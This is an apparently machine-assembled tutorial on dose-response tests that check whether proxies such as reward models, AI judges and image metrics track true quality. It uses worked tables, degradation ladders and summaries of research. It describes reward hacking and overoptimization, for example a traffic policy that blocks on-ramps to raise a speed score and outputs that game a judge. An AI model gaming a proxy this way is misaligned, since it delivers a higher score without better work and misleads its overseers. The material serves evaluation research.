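# Dose-response tests for checking that a proxy metric tracks real quality

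## What a proxy's dose-response curve shows that a correlation does not

A proxy is a score that people use in place of the true quality, which is what they care about but cannot easily observe, such as whether an answer is correct, a program is safe, or a patient survives. People who oversee AI systems rely heavily on proxies because a language model can write thousands of answers in the time an expert needs to check a few.

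The most common proxies in this work are reward models, AI judges and confidence scores. A reward model is a neural network trained on human comparisons between outputs to score how good a new output looks. An AI judge is a language model that rates another model's work. A confidence score is a model's own estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. These scores lead directly to actions. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) describes deployed language models as containing safety classifiers, quality scorers and routing rules that turn a score into a decision to respond, refuse, regenerate or pass the case to a person.

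Checking a proxy requires gold labels, the best available measurements of true quality. These may be test results for code and the verdict of a panel of physicians for medical advice. Gold labels can be wrong too. In *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, Choi, Nam and Lee (2026) use the combined ratings of several people as gold, and note that this is a human aggregate, not a hidden truth.

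Evaluators who have gold labels usually compute one number. It may be a correlation, which is 1 when proxy and quality lie on a rising straight line and 0 when they have no linear relation. For reward models it is usually ranking accuracy, the share of test comparisons in which the proxy scores the better output higher. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes ranking accuracy as the primary metric for reward models and argues that it is too coarse because it treats all of a proxy's errors as equally harmful. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) notes that benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report accuracy but not calibration. Calibration is how closely a stated score or probability matches the observed quality or frequency. For example, if a model is well calibrated, 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right.

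A dose-response test replaces the single correlation number with a curve. The tester checks whether true quality keeps rising as the proxy rises, over the whole range of scores in which people will use the proxy.

### Where the term comes from

Pharmacologists and toxicologists draw a dose-response curve by giving different amounts of a substance and plotting the size of the effect, or the share of subjects that show it, against the amount. In *The Emergence of the Dose–Response Concept in Biology and Medicine*, Calabrese (2016) traces the experimental work to the 1880s, when Robert Koch and others were timing how long bacteria survived in disinfectants. Trevan later argued that researchers should measure what percentage of a group responds at each dose instead of looking for the smallest toxic dose. He introduced the LD50, the dose that kills half the group.

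Dose-response curves do not always go in one direction. Hugo Schulz found that disinfectants that suppressed yeast metabolism at high doses stimulated it at low ones. He first assumed he had made a mistake. Calabrese gives a later example of how an analyst can miss such a shape. Bryan and Shimkin, studying chemical carcinogens, fitted a model that allowed only increases in tumors, so they had to treat any decrease at low doses as random variation. Fitting a curve that cannot fall to a proxy's scores could hide a real decrease in the same way.

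A 1965 address by the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill brought the idea into the wider debate about evidence. *The Environment and Disease* listed nine things to consider when deciding whether an association is causal, and the fifth was a "biological gradient, or dose-response curve". Hill used smoking as his example. Among British doctors, yearly deaths from lung cancer per 1,000 were 0.07 for non-smokers, 0.57 for those who smoked 1 to 14 cigarettes a day, 1.39 for 15 to 24, and 2.27 for 25 or more. Comparing only smokers with non-smokers would have shown a difference, but Hill thought the steady rise added "a very great deal" to that evidence.

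But he said that if light smokers had died more often than heavy smokers, the case for causation would have been weaker, though not necessarily lost, and would have needed a more complex explanation. He warned that a satisfactory measure of the dose is often hard to get, as with dust in a factory. He also said that none of his nine points was indispensable or could settle the matter. Forty years later, Lucas and McMichael added in *Association or causation* that a gradient can come from a confounder, a third factor linked to both exposure and disease that has a gradient of its own. They also noted that many real effects have thresholds or bends, as alcohol's effect on mortality does.

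The worry about confounders applies to proxies in almost the same way. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined five public sets of labels of the kind that evaluators use to check AI judges. They found that predictors using only surface form could reproduce 55 to 67 percent of the labels, including 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark. So a judge that responded only to length and layout could still produce a rising curve, as long as those features correlated with quality.

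### A thousand scored outputs

Suppose an AI judge scores 1,000 outputs from 1 to 4, and experts then grade the true quality of each as 0, 1 or 2.

| Proxy score | Number of outputs | True quality | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | all 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | all 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 190 | all 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 30 | 20 have 0, 10 have 2 | 0.67 |

The 20 worthless outputs in the bottom row get undeserved scores because they have something the judge rewards, perhaps an air of authority. Gans models a flawed reward this way, as a weighted sum of true quality and a spurious feature that happened to be rewarded in the preference data.

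The correlation between score and quality here is 0.87 (a covariance of 0.581, divided by standard deviations of 0.859 and 0.781). Despite this high correlation, the 30 outputs with the top score of 4 have an average quality of 0.67, compared with 0.70 for all 1,000 outputs. Keeping only those 30 is slightly worse than picking at random, and much worse than keeping the outputs that score 3.

Each row of the table is a bin, a group of cases with similar proxy scores, and the last column gives each bin's average quality. A curve is monotone if it never falls as the input rises, and strictly monotone if it always rises. The averages here are 0, 1, 2 and 0.67, so this curve is not monotone, because it falls from 2 to 0.67.

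A proxy without this fault can also have a correlation of 0.87, so a figure below 1 is not in itself a warning. Imagine a noisier judge that gives each score from 1 to 4 as often as the gamed judge does. All 30 of its top-scoring outputs have quality 2. Its errors are among the 300 outputs with a score of 2, of which 90 have quality 0, 120 have quality 1 and 90 have quality 2. Everything else is as before. Average quality by score is now 0, 1, 2, 2, which never falls as the score rises, and the correlation is again 0.87. Over all pairs of outputs that differ in quality, with tied scores counting as half right, the gamed judge orders 97 percent correctly and the noisier judge 95 percent. Yet for a user who releases only the top-scoring outputs, the noisier judge is three times as good.

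This is because both statistics weight each part of the range by the number of outputs, or pairs of outputs, in it. Only 3 percent of the outputs have a score of 4. Users often weight the range quite differently. For example, best-of-n selection draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports that at n = 64, about half the selected outputs come from the top 1 percent of scores.

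They also measured how often real reward models fail among their highest-scoring responses. Using a public dataset from 2024, they looked at 13 reward models on five tasks, with 32 responses to each prompt. The pattern in the table appeared in 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, where the top-scoring eighth of responses had a smaller share of correct answers than the responses as a whole. All six were on the same task, a set of Python programming problems.

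Ranking accuracy was still useful there. Gui and colleagues wanted to predict where a limit on n would help, and their own statistic, which uses only the top of the curve, did only slightly better than ranking accuracy (0.983 against 0.972, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A low ranking accuracy is a decent sign of a problem, but you need the curve to find out at which scores the problem occurs.

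### Two curves from the same table

The last column of the table is the quality-by-score curve, E[Q|P], which is the average true quality Q among cases with a given proxy score P. The same 1,000 outputs also yield a score-by-quality curve, E[P|Q], which is the average proxy score among cases of a given true quality. The 500 outputs of quality 0 (480 with a score of 1 and the 20 that game the judge) have an average score of 1.12, the 300 of quality 1 average 2.00, and the 200 of quality 2 average 3.05. This curve is strictly monotone, so a tester who drew only this one would pass the judge.

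The 20 gamed outputs are 4 percent of the bad outputs, so they barely change the average score for quality 0. But they make up two thirds of the top scorers, so most of the top scorers are bad.

A user who has a score and must decide whether to accept the output needs the curve of quality by score, which shows how good the output is likely to be given that score. A developer needs the curve of score by quality to check whether the judge's score would rise if the output really improved.

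Weather forecasters have worked with this distinction for decades. Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, split the joint distribution of forecasts and observations in two ways, which for proxies reads

p(P, Q) = p(Q|P) p(P) = p(P|Q) p(Q).

Calculating p(Q|P) from p(P|Q) requires p(Q), the mix of good and bad cases in the pool, which the judge does not determine. Suppose the developer improves the model that writes the outputs, so that 1,000 new ones include 100 of quality 0, 300 of quality 1 and 600 of quality 2. The judge scores as before, giving a 4 to 4 percent of the bad outputs and 5 percent of the good ones. The average scores at the three quality levels stay at 1.12, 2.00 and 3.05. But the outputs scored 4 now include 4 bad ones and 30 good ones, and their average quality is 1.76. That is above the new overall average of 1.50 but still below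 the average of 2 for outputs scored 3.

A rising score-by-quality curve therefore does not guarantee a rising quality-by-score curve, even when nobody games the score. Gui and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the score is true quality plus an independent random error. The average score then rises one for one with quality. But average quality is guaranteed to rise with the score, whatever the mix of qualities, only if the error distribution is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never bends upward. The normal distribution meets this condition, but heavy-tailed distributions, in which the probability of huge errors falls off slowly, do not.

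For example, suppose half the outputs have quality 0 and half have quality 1, and each score is the quality plus an error drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. An output with a score of 2 then has a 75 percent chance of being good. At a score of 10 the chance falls to 60 percent, and at 100 it falls to 51 percent. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 barely helps distinguish good outputs from bad ones. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, an output with a score of 10 would almost certainly be good.

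The reverse implication fails too, as swapping the columns of the original table shows. Quality now runs from 1 to 4 and the judge's scores from 0 to 2. Of the 30 outputs of the highest quality, 20 are so unusual that the judge gives them a 0. Average quality still rises with score (1.12, 2.00, 3.05), so a user who filters by score does well. But average score by quality is 0, 1, 2, 0.67. A developer whose model advanced from quality 3 to quality 4 would see its average score fall from 2 to 0.67, and might well undo the change.

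### What can serve as the dose

In a drug trial, the experimenter sets the dose. When testing a proxy, any of three quantities can serve as the dose, and results for one do not necessarily hold for the others.

The dose can be the observed score and the response true quality, which gives the quality-by-score curve. The tester collects existing outputs, sorts them by score and looks up their gold labels. The test is observational, like Hill's smoking data. But smoking causes cancer, whereas a high score does not cause quality, so a change that raises the score may leave quality the same.

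The tester can instead set the quality and measure the score, usually by damaging good outputs on purpose. This gives a curve of score against quality, or a few points on one. *DongYuan* (2026), which describes a medical diagnosis system, reports such a check on an AI judge. The system's developers paraphrased expert-approved answers, made fluent copies with altered medical facts, and found that the judge scored the altered copies 38.3 percent lower. The score moved in the right direction, but two levels of quality are not enough to show the shape of the curve. *ChartGenEval* (2026), on programs that generate levels for rhythm games, reports a self-similarity score that moved in the wrong direction. Overwriting levels with one short repeating pattern raised the score by 62 percent, so a developer who maximized it would get repetitive levels.

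Finally, the dose can be the strength of an intervention. For an AI system, this is usually how hard someone optimizes against the proxy, by drawing more samples or training longer. The response is true quality at each strength, and overoptimization is the stage where raising the proxy further lowers true quality. Choi and colleagues show that, for gentle optimization, the correlation and the spread of true quality determine only the initial rate of gain. Whether the gain then tails off depends on another coefficient, which can differ between proxies with equal correlations. In medicine, the intervention is a treatment and the proxy is a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome such as fracture or death.

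Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models use the same kind of dose when they alter a model's internal activity by varying amounts. *Criterion E2*, a reporting standard for that work, requires testing at least seven strengths, and its expected curve has both a threshold, below which little happens, and a plateau. A curve with a plateau is monotone but not strictly monotone.

People most easily confuse a plot of true quality against observed scores with one against optimization strength, since both put true quality on the vertical axis. In the table, 30 of 1,000 outputs have a score of 4, and a third of those are good. Optimizing against that judge would produce many more 4s, but the share that are good might not stay at a third.

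## Deciding what shape the intended use requires

Whether a proxy has to rise steadily with true quality depends on what people do with the score. A team that only discards outputs below a cutoff can tolerate faults that would ruin a search for the best output in a thousand. It helps to write down the use and the shape it requires before collecting gold labels, because real curves are nearly always somewhat irregular, and a tester who decides afterwards whether that matters can justify either answer.

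The table covers five common uses and three faults. A plateau is a range where quality does not rise with the score, a constant offset is a fixed amount added to every score, and a dip is a range where quality falls as the score rises.

| Use | What matters | Plateau | Constant offset | Dip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject at a cutoff | Which side of the required quality the curve is on | Usually harmless | Harmful if the team chose the cutoff without gold labels | Harmful if it crosses the required quality |
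| Send the lowest scores to review | How many bad outputs score low | Harmful if reviewers run out of time inside it | Harmless if they read a fixed share | Harmful if it puts bad outputs out of their reach |
| Compare two systems' averages | The whole curve, which should be straight | Harmful | Harmless if both systems get it | Harmful |
| Pick the best of many | The top | Wastes samples | Harmless | Harmful near the top |
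| Train on the score | Everything training can reach | Wastes training and adds risk | Harmless | Harmful once training gets there |

### Cutoffs and review queues

Suppose a team wants to release an answer only if it has at least a 60 percent chance of being correct. A cutoff works if the quality-by-score curve is under 60 percent for scores below the cutoff and at least 60 percent for scores above it. If six score bins, ordered from lowest to highest, have 20, 40, 30, 70, 90 and 80 percent correct, a cutoff between the third and fourth bins works even though the curve dips twice. If the last bin had 50 percent correct, no single cutoff would work.

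An offset matters when the cutoff comes from outside the test. If all stated confidences are ten points too high, a team that releases every answer with a stated confidence of at least 90 percent will release worse answers than it intended. The offset doesn't affect a team that uses gold labels to find its cutoff.

A cutoff needs to let through fewer wrong outputs when someone keeps drawing until one passes. Say 10 percent of a model's answers are correct, and an automatic checker passes 90 percent of the correct ones and 5 percent of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 90 correct and 45 wrong ones pass, so a passing answer has a two-thirds chance of being correct, and more draws cannot improve on that. With up to four draws, the user ends up with a correct answer 29 percent of the time, against 31 percent if the checker never passed a wrong one. With up to 64 draws, the figures are 67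 percent and nearly 100 percent. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that, in general, false passes hardly matter when draws are few but limit the chance of getting a correct answer when draws are many. That limit also depends on the model. If half its answers were correct, about 95 percent of the answers the same checker passed would be correct. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) also derives the shortfall from both the checker's errors and the generator's coverage of good answers.

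Sending the lowest-scoring outputs to human reviewers relies on the low end of the curve. The gamed judge from the 1,000-output example does well here, because it gives 480 of the 500 worthless outputs its lowest score. The other 20 escape review, and whether that matters depends on the damage each can do. For review, it often makes sense to define true quality as the absence of a serious fault, since outputs can average 8 out of 10 even when one in twenty is disastrous.

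### Comparing averages

Even a strictly monotone curve can be too weak for comparing two systems by average score. Suppose quality is exactly the square of the score. A steady system scores 5 every time, so its mean quality is 25. An erratic system scores 0 or 9 equally often, so its mean score is 4.5 and its mean quality is (0 + 81)/2 = 40.5. The steady system has the higher average score, but the erratic one is much better. This happens even though the proxy has no noise, ranks every pair of outputs correctly, and has a 0.96 correlation with quality over whole-number scores from 0 to 9 in equal numbers.

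Any bend in the curve makes such reversals possible. Where the curve bends upward, a system with a mixture of low and high scores can have a slightly lower average score than a system whose outputs all get a middling score, but higher average quality. Where it bends downward, the mixture can have a higher average score but lower average quality. Only a straight line that is the same for both systems rules out these reversals.

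One remedy is to convert each score into the quality expected at that score, here by squaring it, and average the results. But the expected quality at a given score depends on the mix of good and bad outputs, which usually differs between two systems worth comparing. It is safer to check how the average score varies with quality. If the average score at each quality level is a + b × quality, with b positive and the same a and b for both systems, then the mean score is a + b × mean quality, and noise in individual scores averages out. An offset shared by both systems only changes a, but an offset for one system alone, perhaps because the judge favors its style, changes the difference between their mean scores.

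### Picking the best output

For best-of-n, only the order of the scores matters. Squaring a set of positive scores, for example, would not change which output is picked. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a proxy equal to true quality plus a constant has the wrong value everywhere but still ranks outputs perfectly. The constant can even vary between prompts, because best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt.

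As n grows, higher parts of the curve matter more. At n = 4, only 4 percent of picks come from the top 1 percent of scores, compared with about half at n = 64, so a proxy may work well at n = 4 and badly at n = 64. Quality doesn't always dip at the top, though. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI judges picked among answers to medical and science questions, and the average gain over a single answer grew from 7.8 points at n = 4 to 17.2 at n = 40. The measure of quality was itself the score of a stronger language model.

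### Training on the score

A metric used for training has to track quality over the widest range of outputs, because outputs that the starting model almost never produced can become common during training. A test on the starting model's outputs may contain no examples of them. If quality levels off while the score can still rise, training keeps raising the score without improving anything, and it moves the model further from the outputs that anyone has checked.

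A flat score-by-quality curve can also slow training. If a reward model gives a mediocre answer 0.501 and an excellent one 0.502, it ranks them correctly but barely distinguishes them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training is slow when the scores of a model's likely outputs vary little. Their lower limit on the time needed for a given improvement scales as the variance to the power −1/3, so a thousandfold smaller variance makes the limit ten times longer. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore train a model more slowly than a much less accurate one would. The variance also depends on the model in training, so a reward model that works well for one model may work poorly for another.

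Zhang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on fixed outputs does not reliably predict its usefulness as a training reward. They had judges grade answers against lists of criteria, either by marking each criterion true or false or by giving a rating from 0 to 10, and trained small language models using the grades as rewards. They measured the judges' accuracy against gold labels from three stronger models.

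Training with ratings produced a better model than training with true-or-false judgments in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons, although they lowered the judge's accuracy in all four settings. With the smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, ratings raised accuracy in three of four settings but did better in only three of eight comparisons. If anything, then, ratings helped training more where they lowered the judge's accuracy. But many of the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and the accuracy figure for ratings includes partial credit, so it is not strictly comparable with the figure for true-or-false judgments.

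Ties may explain part of this. The training method compares eight answers to the same question, and if all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from them. Ratings reduced ties in all eight settings. Yet in one medical setting, asking the judge for a verdict with no written critique raised the share of tied pairs from 35 to 69 percent, and the trained model was no worse. Accuracy also matters to some extent. When the judge had to assess all criteria at once, its accuracy fell in seven of eight settings, and the trained models did worse in 10 of 16 comparisons. But accuracy on fixed outputs is weak evidence of what training will do, so a developer who plans to train on a judge's scores has to measure the effect of training itself.

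### How far a correlation can suffice

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, argue that a correlation can be enough if optimization stays close to where someone measured it. They begin with a starting policy, where a policy is the rule by which a system chooses what to do or write. Proxy and true quality have a correlation r, greater than 0, over what the starting policy does. For a new policy, they prove that

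(gain in quality)/σ_Q ≥ (1/r) × [(gain in score)/σ_P − √((1 − r²) × χ²)].

Each gain is the new policy's average quality or score minus the starting policy's. σ_Q and σ_P are the standard deviations of quality and score under the starting policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the new policy has moved from the starting one. It equals the average ratio of an output's new probability to its old probability, taken over the new policy's outputs, minus 1. A policy that has not changed has a χ² of 0, and one that makes each of its outputs ten times as likely as before has a χ² of 9.

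To prove this, we measure both quantities in standard deviations and subtract r times quality from the score. The remainder has variance 1 − r². Shifting probability among outputs can raise the average of this remainder by at most its standard deviation times √χ². If the average score has risen by more than that, average quality must have risen too.

The guarantee can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²))/r, which shrinks as r falls, so a poor correlation does not give a better guarantee despite the factor 1/r.

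A small example from Wahi shows the bound at work. A model has five possible outputs, with probabilities of 50, 30, 16, 3.5 and 0.5 percent. Their quality is 0, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1, and their scores are 0, 0.45, 0.80, 0.92 and 1.00. The correlation is 0.93, because the two badly overrated outputs are only 4 percent of what the model produces. Best-of-n then gives these results:

| n | Average score | Average quality | Gain in quality | Gain the bound guarantees |
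|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 | −0.02 | none |

This is a good case for correlation. A developer who has gold labels only for the starting model's outputs could compute the last column for every n. The guarantee is largest at n = 10, close to the true peak at n = 8, even though the proxy's curve falls steeply at the top.

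The bound guarantees no gain once the penalty under the square root exceeds the gain in score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that, for best-of-n, χ² is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), which is 7.26 at n = 16 and 31.3 at n = 64. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the winner's score averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean at n = 16 and 2.34 at n = 64. The bound therefore guarantees a gain only if the correlation is above 0.42 at n = 4, 0.76 at n = 16, 0.91 at n = 64 and 0.99 at n = 1,000.

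A cleverer proof would not help. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case among all possible definitions of true quality that have the given correlation with the proxy. Writing g for the gain in score in standard deviations, their limit on the gain in quality is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

Squaring and rearranging shows that this bound is positive exactly when Laidlaw and colleagues' bound is, which is when g exceeds √((1 − r²) × χ²). When g doesn't exceed that value, some true quality with the same correlation gains nothing or falls. If the new policy does things that the starting policy never did, neither bound applies, because the correlation doesn't limit how bad those things can be.

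The bound can also fail to guarantee any improvement when improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy would raise both score and quality, but the bound never gets above zero.

They also tested the idea by subtracting a penalty based on χ² from the proxy during training. In a traffic simulator where the proxy was average speed, a system trained without the penalty had its cars block highway on-ramps to keep the main road flowing. True quality, based on commute times, fell from −2.28 to −57.38. With the penalty, it rose to −1.15. Training with the best version of the penalty improved on the starting policy in all five environments. However, these results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true quality, and a developer without gold labels for the trained system could not have chosen it that way.

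### Why unhackable proxies are so rare

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) look for a proxy that is safe however far it is optimized. They call a proxy hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the average score while lowering average quality, as switching between the steady and erratic systems in the squaring example can. They prove that if every policy is available, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as true quality does. The only exceptions are trivial cases in which the proxy or true quality is the same for every policy. The same result holds when the choice is limited to policies that score nearly as high as possible.

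One of their examples is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1, while the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot has to follow a fixed plan, but not if its plan can be random. A plan that cleans the attic and kitchen with 90% probability, and otherwise cleans nothing, has an average score of 0.9 and an average quality of 1.8. Always cleaning only the attic has a score of 1 and a quality of 1, so a robot choosing between these two plans by score would pick the worse one.

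Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because a hackable proxy may never lead an optimizer to switch to a worse policy. Laidlaw and colleagues require only that the new policy be better than the starting one, so a correlation can be enough for them.

The strict standard is more realistic when the choice is among a fixed list of policies. Unless all the policies on the list behave alike, some unhackable proxy exists that doesn't rank them exactly as true quality does. A team choosing among 12 finished models can measure each one's average score and quality and check all 66 pairs for reversals, but a team that trains on the score can't do this because it has no fixed list.

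## Building graded cases whose true quality is known

A dose-response test needs outputs that cover every quality level that matters for the use, and someone must have measured their true quality. Ordinary outputs rarely cover that range, because a good model seldom produces terrible answers and few outputs get the highest scores. Testers can ask experts for gold labels, choose tasks with checkable answers, or use a stronger model in place of people. They can also make a ladder, which is a set of copies of one good output, each more damaged than the last.

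### Sources of gold labels

Experts can give partial credit and notice faults that nobody anticipated. For example, *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares automatic graders with experts who scored proofs from 0 to 7. It measures ranking agreement within each problem, so a grader gets no credit for recognizing which problems are easy. But experts are slow and expensive, and they disagree. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of AI essay graders, uses the difference in severity between two trained human raters as a baseline for judging the AI's severity. This baseline requires at least two people to label some of the same cases.

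If a program can check the answers, as with many math and coding problems, a tester can collect thousands of labels with little effort. Each label is usually just pass or fail, but the share of passes in a bin gives a graded measure of quality. The checker can have errors of its own, so it needs to be tested too. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code*, Asjad (2026) studied decompiled code, which is source code that a tool reconstructs from a finished program. A language model had rewritten the code to make it more readable, and at first the rewritten code seemed to pass its tests about 20 percentage points less often than the raw code. The gap came from bugs in the test software, which broke when the model followed its instructions to rename functions and add comments. After the bugs were fixed, the raw code passed 77 of 125 tests and the rewritten code passed 75.

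A stronger "gold" model can label far more outputs than people can, including the unusual ones that appear during training. But the proxy and the gold model may share faults, such as scoring long answers too highly, and the test cannot detect these. An automatic scorer's agreement with people can also be modest. *SANE* (2026) reports rank correlations between automatic scorers and human ratings of summaries of 0.33 for fluency and 0.55 for coherence. A gold model therefore needs its own check against human labels over the same range of quality.

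The tester knows the order of the cases in a ladder because the tester damaged them deliberately. Language models can do much of this editing. *FLAWS* (2025), for example, is a benchmark of scientific papers into which a model has inserted errors. Since the tester knows where each error is, they can check whether a judge found it or lowered the score for some other reason.

But planted errors may differ from the ones models make naturally. A ladder also gives only the score-by-quality curve, so the gamed judge from the 1,000-output example would probably pass. Nobody making a ladder would think to write the few bad outputs that fooled it.

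### Designing a ladder

For example, a tester might take a medical answer that experts have approved and make copies with one, two and four factual errors. Each copy should keep the errors from the previous copy and add more. Otherwise, a copy with two trivial errors might be better than a copy with one serious error, and the assumed order of quality would be wrong.

It is best to directly damage the output that the metric scores. *LLM-as-Judge for Semantic Judging of Powerline Segmentation in UAV Inspection* (2026) describes a test that corrupted drone photographs at three levels of severity. A neural network then traced the power lines in them, and an AI judge graded the tracings. Fixing the severity of the corruption therefore didn't fix the quality of the tracings. Some came out almost empty, and the judge reliably gave those low scores, but a test is easy to pass when the damage is that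 heavy.

More steps show the shape of the curve in more detail, but only if people can tell the steps apart. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) uses a scale with nine levels of error severity, but human raters in a pilot study could reliably distinguish only six. Four to seven steps is reasonable for most ladders, with the smallest differences between steps where people using the score need the most detail.

To confirm that the steps are ranked correctly, the tester can show people two neighboring steps from the same ladder, unlabeled and in random order, and ask which is better. If they split about evenly, the tester should merge the two steps or increase the difference between them. Otherwise, a flat stretch in the judge's scores might only mean that nothing important changed. The raters have to be experts for some faults, such as a wrong drug dose, which can look fine to anyone else.

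The judge should score each copy separately, with no hint about which step it is. In an example from *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), GPT-4o found one error in a text when the prompt gave no expected number, and exactly six when told to expect six. It reached six by counting things like the spacing around punctuation as errors.

Length and style need to stay the same at every step, or the judge's scores may reflect them instead of quality. Replacing "twice daily" with "four times daily" keeps the length nearly constant, whereas deleting a sentence does not. If a language model makes the edits, it should also rewrite the undamaged copy, so that every copy has the same traces of editing. Another safeguard is a control copy with the same number of harmless edits. If harmless edits lower the score as much as harmful ones, the judge is reacting to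 the editing.

Damaging one property at a time also helps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a test of an AI rater that grades chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The developers took a chain of thought that a person had judged perfect and damaged either its legibility or its coverage, meaning how much of the necessary reasoning it includes. The rater's scores eventually matched the expected ones, but the developers had been improving its prompt on these same cases, so an independent test would need new cases.

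A ladder made by damaging a source can't contain a copy better than that source. If the judge must choose among excellent outputs, the tester needs excellent sources or experts who can improve the sources. The steps just below the top should have small faults, because those are the differences that matter when most outputs are good.

### A small ladder with numbers

Here a judge scores five medical answers from 0 to 10. Each answer has copies with one, two and four planted errors, and a control copy with four harmless edits.

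| Answer | No errors | 1 error | 2 errors | 4 errors | 4 harmless edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| B | 8 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| C | 9 | 8 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| D | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| E | 9 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 9 |
| Average | 8.4 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 4.8 | 8.2 |

Four errors lower the average score by 3.6 points, while four harmless edits lower it by only 0.2, so the judge is mostly responding to the errors. Excluding the control copies, the correlation between the number of errors and the score is −0.84. But the first error raises the average from 8.4 to 8.6. With one error added, answer C's score fell, A's and E's stayed the same, and B's and D's rose.

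This judge could screen out answers with four errors, but there is no sign that it can tell a correct answer from one with a single error. Five answers are far too few to show that the rise of 0.2 is more than chance. Still, the tester can use the result to decide where to add cases.

The scores for an individual answer may also rise as errors are added, even when the averages don't. Here they rise at some point for B and D but never for A, C and E, so three of the five ladders, or 60 percent, are in order.

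### An image metric that failed near the top

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is a common measure of image generators. It compares the mean and covariance of features that an image-recognition network extracts from generated and real images, and a lower value is supposed to mean better images. The 2017 paper that introduced FID tested it with simple distortions such as noise and blur, and FID rose as the images got worse.

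In *Rethinking FID* (2024), Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues tried a more complex distortion. They converted images into the compressed code that some generators use, replaced random parts of it, and rebuilt the images. Replacing about a fifth of the code made the images visibly worse, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02.

They also tracked the image generator Stable Diffusion as it refined its images over 100 steps. FID improved during the early steps, when the images were very noisy, but got worse in the last two, even though the images were still improving. A ladder with only widely spaced levels would have missed this. In a separate comparison, human raters preferred the complete generator's images 92.5 percent of the time over those from a version that stopped early, but FID was better for the early version.

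Later papers found further failures in FID. *Normalizing Flow-Based Metric for Image Generation* (2024) reports that even a little ordinary noise can improve FID. Chen (2026), in *What FID Hides*, started from random noise and adjusted the images only until their features had the right mean and covariance. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was better than that of real photographs (24.7 versus 58.6). FID is still widely used, according to *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026), which found that FID's relation to quality depends on the set of real images chosen for comparison.

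A metric can also fail a ladder by not moving. In *The Fault in Our Metrics*, Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) distorted 5,000 images at six noise levels. Two established measures, precision and recall, stayed at 1.00 throughout, while the distance that the researchers propose as a replacement rose from 31.4 to 35.0, as it should. Jayasumana, Chen and the normalizing-flow paper also propose new metrics, and people who propose a metric usually choose the distortions used to test it. Failing one well-made ladder is therefore stronger evidence against the old metric than passing it is for the new one.

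### One hundred ladders of preferences

In *Incoherent Values?* (June 2026), Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar gave language models 100 seven-step ladders to test whether the models' preferences are coherent. Their results therefore do not show how well any proxy tracks true quality, but a tester could use the same method on a judge.

Each ladder began with a statement about the world. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three less desirable and three more desirable versions, with the original in the middle. Human reviewers flagged 35 ladders for revision, some because they changed several things at once and others because they only used stronger adjectives.

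Another model, GPT-5.5, then audited 146 ladders. It chose the better statement in every pair of steps, sorted all seven steps from a random order, and assessed whether each change from one step to the next affected only the intended property. The 100 ladders in the experiment passed all three checks, but the last check was lenient. Only 9 of the 146 ladders clearly passed it for all six changes, and another 115 counted as passing with inconclusive results. No people confirmed the final order, and Ajavi and colleagues recommend a study that compares human and model judgments of the steps. The lack of human confirmation would be more serious in a test of an AI judge, because the judge and the auditing model could have the same blind spots.

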